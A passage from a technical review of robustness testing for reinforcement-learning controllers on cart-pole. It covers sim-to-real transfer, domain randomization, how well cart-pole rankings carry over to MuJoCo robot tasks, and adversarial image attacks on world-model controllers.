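new voltage = old voltage + (h/τ) × (requested voltage − old voltage)
```

Here *h* is the time step, 0.01 seconds, and *τ* is a constant set to 0.3 seconds. The voltage therefore moves only a thirtieth of the remaining distance at each step, and can change by at most 1.3 volts in 0.02 seconds.

The filter delays changes in voltage. If the policy commands a full reversal, the voltage takes about 0.2 seconds to cross zero. A swing-up policy can learn to anticipate this delay, so Xu and Tran kept the filter on during training. They did not filter the balancing policy, which could hardly have tolerated the delay, since a deviation with a growth rate of about 5 per second nearly triples in 0.2 seconds.

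### Seven policies, one success

With the filter in place, Xu and Tran trained the seven policies, five of them with domain randomization. For some of the five, the range of randomized values started at zero and widened over the first 100 or 500 episodes, a simple form of curriculum learning.

The researchers tested each policy in 100 simulated episodes of 7 seconds at three levels of disturbance, and counted how often the pole came within 15 degrees of vertical while the cart and pole were moving slowly enough. The table gives these counts and the outcome in the laboratory. The two policies without randomization come from separate training runs.

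| Values randomized in training | Range widened gradually | Clean | Moderate | Severe | Worked in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, by up to 10% | yes | 100 | 100 | 88 | no |
| All, by up to 10% | no | 100 | 100 | 0 | no |
| None | – | 100 | 100 | 83 | no |
| Three motor values, by up to 5% | yes | 100 | 100 | 100 | yes |
| Three motor values and hinge friction, by up to 10% | yes | 100 | 100 | 88 | no |
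| Three motor values and hinge friction, by up to 10% | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| None | – | 100 | 100 | 82 | no |

The three motor values were the rotor's inertia, the torque per unit of current and the voltage the motor generates when it turns. Xu and Tran wanted some variety in training without moving far from a model that had already worked for balancing, so they chose values that a sensitivity analysis had shown to have a low to moderate effect on the motion.

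Even the successful policy did much worse on the real cart. In simulation it brought the pole near vertical in about 2 seconds, but in the laboratory the pole typically took 15 to 40 seconds to settle upright, including the hand-over to the balancing policy. The system could also raise the pole again after a tap knocked it down. One of the failed policies kept the pole swinging for 200 seconds without getting it close enough to vertical for the hand-over.

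The policy that worked on the real cart and pole stood out in simulation only when disturbances were added. It was the only one to reach upright in every severe episode. Under moderate disturbance, its scores also varied far less, with a standard deviation of 11, compared with 212 to 344 for the other policies that could raise the pole. This is encouraging for robustness tests in simulation, but only one of the seven policies succeeded, so a measure unrelated to real performance would still have a one in seven chance of picking it.

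It is less clear why that policy succeeded. It differed from the others both in which values varied and in how much. Each setting had only one training run, so the random starting weights may have mattered too. A problem with the training script prevented Xu and Tran from training a matching policy without the gradual widening. They describe their findings as evidence from a limited set of trials, not as a definitive conclusion. The laboratory result also depended on hand-tuning, since they had to loosen their first rule for switching to the balancing policy after it proved too strict on the cart.

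Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. The policy with no successes under severe disturbance is also given an average time of 2.88 seconds to reach upright, which is impossible if it never got there. The zero may be a misprint. The physical values are said to vary by 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10 per cent in the tests, which would be negligible next to the 5 or 10 per cent used in training. If the test figures are really fractions, the variations were 1, 5 and 10 per cent. Otherwise, nearly all of the disturbance came from noise in the readings and voltages.

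The reward probably has a flaw, because the policy that never raised the pole had the best scores, around −910, while successful policies scored about −1,330 without disturbance. A policy loses 10 points for each step the pole hangs still, or 7,000 over a full episode, so the −910 suggests that these episodes ended early. Driving off the track loses only 100 points. If that also ends the episode, crashing within about a second loses fewer points than a successful swing-up. Lange and colleagues guarded against this in their own experiment by making the penalty for a crash twice the discounted penalty for letting the pole hang forever.

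Bantel had also found that a little randomization worked better than a lot. When he varied the hinge friction by up to 6 per cent in training, the average ratio of real to simulated scores was 1. At 12 per cent, the ratios scattered widely. Varying the cart's friction by 3 per cent made no clear difference. Both studies suggest measuring the cart first and then randomizing only within the remaining uncertainty. Training on a wide range of poles worked well for balancing in simulation, but that is a different problem from moving a controller to a real cart.

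### Why swing-up is more sensitive to friction

A balancing policy can correct a small error a few hundredths of a second later, while the cart and pole are still moving slowly. A swing-up policy has to add energy over several swings, with the cart moving further and faster, so friction can remove more of that energy.

Bantel's results fit this explanation. Most policies that learned to swing the pole up in a simulator without friction couldn't raise the real one, and the rest took more than ten seconds. After he added the measured friction and motor forces to the simulator, a well-trained policy raised the real pole in under five seconds. When someone tipped the pole over by hand, the policy needed only one swing to bring it back up. He also had to change the training settings, so the more realistic physics may not explain all of the improvement.

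Manrique Escobar, Pappalardo and Guida, in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Robust Control in Robotic Applications*, had earlier tested the two kinds of change separately, though only in simulation. They trained a swing-up policy without friction. It still worked when they raised both masses and the pole's length by 25 per cent, or lowered them by 35 per cent. It failed when they added dry friction between the cart and the ground with a coefficient of 0.3. The masses in the paper imply a drag of about 6 newtons, or about 30 per cent of the maximum push of 20 newtons. After further training with friction, the policy worked with no friction, with the original amount and with a coefficient of 0.8.

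A policy can therefore tolerate large errors in its simulator's values and still fail because the simulator leaves out a force. A missing force may also have affected Xu and Tran's swing-up policies. The equations in their simulator include only friction that grows with speed, so even randomizing every value in them could not prepare a policy for the constant friction that Bantel measured.

The false energy that Euler's method adds also matters more in swing-up. Bantel found that with Gym's usual time step, this energy soon lifts a hanging pole upright without any push. A policy trained in that simulator would therefore practise an easier swing-up than the real one. He avoided this with semi-implicit Euler, a slightly different method that updates the positions using the newly calculated speeds.

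### Learning on the real cart

Training on the hardware from the start avoids the sim-to-real gap. Lange and colleagues did this for the combined task of swinging the pole up and balancing it, using an updated version of neural fitted Q-iteration, a method Riedmiller published in 2005. The algorithm stores every step recorded on the cart. After each episode, it uses all of them to recalculate the expected future penalty for each action, then trains a network to predict these penalties.

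The policy chose one of three speeds for the cart (left, stop or right) 20 times a second. Since it set speeds instead of forces, the motor's own controller set the force, so the policy probably didn't have to compensate for much of the friction.

The 100-millisecond delay was a bigger problem. When the policy chooses an action, its last two commands have not yet taken full effect, so the current reading alone does not determine what happens next. Lange and colleagues therefore gave the network the last six readings and actions. They later tried other history lengths, starting each policy on data from an earlier run. A policy given only the current reading brought the pole to vertical but never kept it there. A history of two was enough, and four, six and twelve gave similar results. They recommend a history that is too long over one that is too short.

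All five training runs succeeded. The policies could reliably swing the pole up after 50 to 70 episodes, and could keep it up for the rest of a 20-second episode after 70 to 120. This took at most about 40 minutes of movement and less than two hours in total. The best policy from each run brought the pole within 10 degrees of vertical in 3 to 3.5 seconds and kept it there, with an average tilt of 1.3 to 1.7 degrees.

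Learning on a real cart requires sturdy equipment. In a typical run, the cart hit the end of its track six to twelve times, and most policies went through a phase of spinning the pole in full circles at increasing speed. Such treatment might have broken Xu and Tran's plastic wheels.

The result also depended on design choices that have little to do with the cart, such as the cost function, the training data and the size of the network. The standard cost function decreased gradually as the pole rose. When Lange and colleagues replaced it with one that decreased only when the pole was near vertical, one run in five never found the upright position in 300 episodes. Adding a single recorded example of a successful swing-up to the data fixed this in both runs they tried. A network with two layers of 20 units, the size Riedmiller used in 2005, kept spinning the pole for about 200 episodes and took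 more than 400 to find its best policy.

In all five runs the policies got worse after about 200 episodes, so someone had to choose which policy to keep. One test was not enough to make that choice, because a short test can produce a ceiling effect even on the real cart. The policy from episode 105 of one run looked fine in its 20-second test, but in several of five longer tests, which lasted up to four minutes, it balanced the pole for a while and then dropped it.

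### Changing the real cart

These hardware experiments mostly test whether a policy works despite the differences between a simulator and one particular cart. A zero-shot test like those in simulation would also involve swapping the pole or adding weight to the cart after training, which neither Xu and Tran nor Lange and colleagues report doing.

Bantel tested two real poles, 0.36 and 0.66 metres long. For swing-up, he trained policies in a simulator that switched between the two poles at random. A few could raise both real poles, but he had to pick them out from many that couldn't. He then trained a policy on random lengths between 0.2 and 1 metre and gave it the length as an extra input. On the real cart, it brought the shorter pole upright but barely lifted the longer one above horizontal. The longer pole is also heavier and needs more energy to raise with the same motor. He calls balancing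 both poles very easy by comparison but gives no detailed results.

Lange and colleagues changed the actions instead. Their final policy could choose from 33 speeds. When they removed the fastest one in each direction, which lowered the top speed by 40 per cent, the policy took about 4.1 seconds instead of 2.3 to swing the pole up and stabilize it. It balanced just as well as before, with an average tilt of about half a degree. This is weaker evidence than a test with a failing motor would be, because the motor still delivered every speed the policy commanded.

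Random actions during training were an accidental and harsher test. The algorithm sometimes substituted them for the policy's choices to gather new experience. Even at the lowest setting, about one random action per second, the pole regularly fell within 20 seconds, though the same policies could balance it for several minutes without them. The five wrong pushes that a resting pole can survive in Gym last only 0.1 seconds in total, and the effect of each one appears in the policy's input almost immediately. On the industrial cart, a single wrong command lasted 0.05 seconds, and its effect did not appear in the policy's input until about 0.1 seconds after the command was sent.

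## Do results on cart-pole predict results on larger tasks?

Cart-pole results can suggest what will happen on larger tasks, but they are a poor guide to which of two methods will do better. In one direct comparison, the algorithm that performed best under changed physics on cart-pole did not perform best on a two-legged robot. Rankings also change from one large task to another, so the problem isn't unique to cart-pole.

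### Weaknesses, working methods and rankings

People draw three kinds of inference from cart-pole experiments. The first is that a weakness exists. If a small false reading makes a trained policy drop the pole, that one example proves the policy is vulnerable and refutes any claim that the training method always produces safe policies. A simple task is enough to show this, but the example doesn't show that a walking robot would have the same weakness.

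Cart-pole results can also show that a method works at all. If policies trained on varied poles keep the pole balanced longer than ordinary ones in a fair comparison, then the method can improve robustness on cart-pole, though it may not help on other tasks.

The third inference, that method A beats method B, needs more evidence. A's lead on any one task has two parts:

```
lead on this task = average lead over all tasks + part peculiar to this task
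```

A controller's result on cart-pole combines an effect that holds across tasks with one specific to cart-pole, and an experiment on cart-pole measures only their sum. Training more policies with different seeds makes that measurement more precise, but separating the two effects requires results from other tasks. The ranking of controllers carries over to larger tasks if the effect specific to cart-pole is small, but it can reverse if that effect is large.

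### The same algorithms on cart-pole and on robots

Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested three algorithms on five tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator popular in robotics research. PPO and TRPO are policy gradient methods, and TRPO limits how far each update can change the policy. DDPG is an actor–critic method for continuous actions. The tasks were a cart-pole with adjustable force, a cart with a two-link pole, and three robots that walk, hop or run.

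The researchers trained 12 policies per algorithm and task on the default physics, then tested them with changed masses. For the robots, they also changed friction and other conditions, such as gravity or wind. The table gives the area under the curve of return against the size of the change. Higher is better, and scores are comparable only within a row.

| Task | PPO | TRPO | DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|
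| Cart-pole | 942 | 676 | 609 |
| Two-link pole | 7,014 | 6,104 | 2,216 |
| Hopper | 1,640 | 1,623 | 1,074 |
| Walker2d | 2,114 | 2,648 | 1,929 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,871 | 2,265 | 1,964 |

PPO leads TRPO on cart-pole by a little over two standard errors but trails it on Walker2d by about two and a half, so choosing between them based on cart-pole would have meant choosing the wrong one for Walker2d. The two are practically tied on Hopper, and the gap on HalfCheetah is only about one standard error. The cart-pole ranking still has some predictive value, since DDPG comes last on four of the five tasks.

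The ranking of algorithms also depends on the disturbance. With noisy readings, TRPO scored highest on cart-pole and DDPG on HalfCheetah, though either lead could have been due to chance. Zhao and colleagues concluded that no algorithm was consistently the most robust.

Their results are more encouraging if the question is only whether a method works at all. They also trained PPO with domain randomization and tested it on all five tasks with changed physics and three kinds of noise. One of the 20 published averages appears to be a copying error. In the other 19 comparisons, domain randomization scored higher than ordinary PPO, although some gains were small.

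The cart-pole result did not predict how much domain randomization would help on HalfCheetah. Under changed physics, domain randomization raised the cart-pole score from 942 to 999, out of a maximum of 1,000, and doubled the HalfCheetah score from 1,871 to 3,748.

### Rankings in benchmarks built for robustness

*RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) provides six MuJoCo tasks with fixed ranges for up to three physical values, such as ground friction and body mass. It also includes tests in which an opponent pushes on the robot. Cart-pole is one of the six tasks, but the paper's comparison of methods omits it, probably because that comparison varies three values at once and the cart-pole task varies at most two.

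The experiments compared ordinary TD3 with domain randomization and three adversarial methods, all built on TD3. Each adversarial method trains the policy against an opponent. In M2TD3 the opponent sets the physical parameters, in RARL it applies forces to the robot, and in NR-MDP it alters the policy's actions.

The table shows the scores of two of these methods, scaled so that ordinary TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1. "Worst" is the score under the least favourable physics, and "average" is the mean score over the whole range.

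| Task | Domain randomization, worst | RARL, worst | Domain randomization, average | RARL, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.06 | 0.44 | 1.65 | 0.69 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.07 | 0.13 | 2.31 | −1.30 |
| Hopper | 0.86 | 0.50 | 2.08 | −0.99 |
| HumanoidStandup | 0.04 | 0.44 | 1.15 | 0.47 |
| Walker | 0.57 | 0.12 | 1.22 | −0.35 |

The ranking of methods is partly stable across tasks. M2TD3 has the best worst-case score on four of the five tasks, and NR-MDP has the lowest on all five. But RARL's worst-case score is higher than domain randomization's on Ant and lower on Walker. If the published margins are standard deviations over the ten seeds, both gaps are more than three standard errors. The HumanoidStandup scores vary too much between seeds to support any ranking.

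The ranking of methods depends even more on the scoring rule than on the task. Domain randomization has the highest average score on all five tasks, but it has the highest worst-case score only on HalfCheetah, where its lead over M2TD3 is too small to be reliable.

On HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, RARL has a better worst case than ordinary TD3 but a lower average. This trade-off may not appear on cart-pole, where one policy can be best on both measures.

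*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is much broader in scope. Its library has over sixty tasks in eleven sets, and users can disturb the readings, the reward, the actions or the environment. A disturbance can be random noise, a deliberate attack, a change to the robot's body or a change to its surroundings, such as a moved table. Users can apply it at every step or only occasionally, in training or only in testing.

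Their experiments can't show whether rankings hold across all these tasks, because they ran each group of methods on only one or two of them. They tested PPO and SAC (Soft Actor-Critic) mainly on HalfCheetah, two methods with safety constraints on Walker2d, and two methods for teams of controllers on a HalfCheetah divided between two controllers. They tested three robust methods (RSC, ATLA and DBC) on two similar robot-arm tasks, opening a door and lifting an object, and RSC was the most robust.

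Neither library is a common standard yet. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey since updated to include the 2025 library, describes both as young, with limited adoption.

### Larger tasks can have simple solutions too

Random guessing finds a good linear policy for cart-pole within a few dozen tries. Mania and colleagues found in 2018 that linear policies can also control walking robots, without neural networks.

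Their training method starts with all weights at zero and picks a random direction to change them in. It runs one episode with the change added and one with it subtracted, then moves the weights towards whichever did better. The full method combines many directions in each update. It also puts the readings on a common scale, adjusts the step size to the spread of the rewards, and ignores the least promising directions.

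This search found linear policies that scored well on all six locomotion tasks it was tested on. On a simulated humanoid, it reached an average reward above 11,500, the highest reported at the time. A high score on these tasks therefore does not prove that an algorithm can learn complicated behaviour.

Simple policies were still much harder to find for the robots than for cart-pole. The best version of the search needed about 2,000 episodes on Hopper and 24,000 on Walker2d to reach the target score.

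The comparison with TRPO again depended on the task. The search needed 1,973 episodes on Hopper, where TRPO needed 10,000, and 20,800 on Ant, where TRPO needed 73,500. On Walker2d, TRPO needed fewer episodes than the search, at 14,250. The comparison favoured the search somewhat, because Mania and colleagues chose its best settings for each task and took TRPO's figures from an earlier paper.

In one study, researchers compared their method with others using three random seeds, as was common practice, then repeated their own method with a hundred. The results were worse and varied widely, and some of the learned policies walked poorly. Using only a few seeds can therefore give misleading results on large benchmarks as well as on cart-pole.

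### What cart-pole leaves out

Cart-pole also lacks several features that can make a controller fail. The table gives examples of Robust Gymnasium tasks that have these features. The last column describes possible failures, not measured results.

| Feature | Example | A failure that CartPole-v1 can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | A robotic hand turns a pen or a block | The object slips from the fingers |
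| Many joints | A four-legged robot walks | One leg fails and the others don't compensate |
| Camera images | A car follows a track from images | A change in the image hides the edge of the track |
| Long-term goals | An arm opens a microwave, puts a kettle inside and turns on a light | An early mistake blocks a later step |
| Other agents | A second arm obstructs an arm that is opening a door | The policy can't cope with interference |

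Contact matters even for a real cart. Xu and Tran's simulator did not model the wheel that slipped and broke in their laboratory. Contact also gives experimenters more to vary, such as ground friction, which Zouitine and colleagues change for three of their robots. CartPole-v1 has no friction.

Some of these features can be added to cart-pole one at a time. Xu and colleagues, for example, gave a controller camera images instead of exact readings. Everything else stays the same, so a drop in performance is easier to explain. But changes to a single-pole task can't show how a robot coordinates 24 joints.

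### Attacks on controllers with a learned world model

Controllers also differ in memory. The usual cart-pole policy uses only the current readings, so a false reading affects it for a single step. Some newer controllers use a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. Dreamer-type controllers compress each camera image into an internal state, carry that state forward in time, and learn partly from episodes generated by the world model.

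In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) attacked four such controllers by making small changes to the images they received. They used ten robot-arm tasks and ten control tasks, including camera-based versions of cart-pole balancing and swing-up. Of their five attacks, two disrupted the controller's choice of action, one lowered its estimate of future reward, and two disturbed its internal state or made that state disagree with the world model's prediction.

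The most damaging attack varied with the task and the controller. Out of 80 combinations, lowering the estimated reward did the most harm in 32, and making the choice of action more random did in 28. One of the other three attacks did the most harm in the remaining 20. Testing only one attack or one task could therefore make a controller look safer than it is.

The ranking of the controllers was steadier. R2-Dreamer had the best average score under disturbance on both sets of tasks, and Dreamer-Pro had the worst. Dreamer-InfoNCE did comparatively well on the robot-arm tasks but less well on the control tasks.

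Zhang and colleagues also varied the timing of the attacks on four of the control tasks. On a scale where 1 is a full score, R2-Dreamer averaged 0.58 when every image was altered. When half of the images were altered, it averaged 0.75 if the altered images were all in the first half of the episode, 0.77 if they alternated with clean ones, and 0.81 if they were all in the second half. Altering every fourth image hardly mattered, with an average of 0.94.

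They attribute the greater harm from early attacks to errors that persist in the controller's memory. This is plausible, but a controller without memory could show the same pattern. If an early attack causes the pole to fall, the controller loses reward for the rest of the episode, even if every later image is accurate. Clearing the controller's memory when the attack stops would help separate the two explanations.

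### Should a method that fails on cart-pole be dropped?

Researchers who rely on small tasks can reasonably reply that cart-pole is useful for weeding out bad methods, even if it doesn't rank good ones. If a method can't keep a pole up, they can skip testing it on a humanoid, which would take weeks of computing time.

Zhao and colleagues trained PPO with deliberately falsified readings, which cut its cart-pole score under changed physics from 942 to 406. On the other four tasks, the method never produced a gain clearly larger than the variation between runs, so dropping it after the cart-pole test would have saved effort and lost little.

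Another of their results is a counterexample. They trained PPO with random noise in the readings, then tested it with noisy readings.

| Task | Ordinary PPO | PPO trained with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 130 | 54 |
| Two-link pole | 923 | 161 |
| Hopper | 593 | 582 |
| Walker2d | 966 | 1,456 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,030 | 1,787 |

This method raised the score by about half on Walker2d and by almost three-quarters on HalfCheetah, so dropping it because of its cart-pole results would have been a mistake.

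The method probably failed on cart-pole because of the amount of noise. Zhao and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to every reading on every task. In MuJoCo's cart-pole, an episode ends when the pole leans more than 0.2 radians, so a typical error in the angle was as large as the maximum permitted lean. The same noise is much milder for a robot whose joints often turn at several radians per second. With less noise, the method might have helped on cart-pole too. The failure reflects the noise setting more than the method, so it was a poor reason to reject the method for other tasks.

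EPOpt, which helped PPO in Packer and colleagues' study only on tasks with adjustable actions, points the same way.

In ARB4WM, Zhang and colleagues tried to remove the attacker's changes by compressing, smoothing or adding noise to the images. Across eight tasks, these defences recovered the least performance on cart-pole balancing and the most on a task where a robot arm slides a plate. The researchers suggest that the defences blur the thin pole, while the plate and table remain easy to recognize. A test on cart-pole alone would have underestimated how well the defences worked on the robot arm task. An attacker who took the defences into account could still undo much of their benefit.
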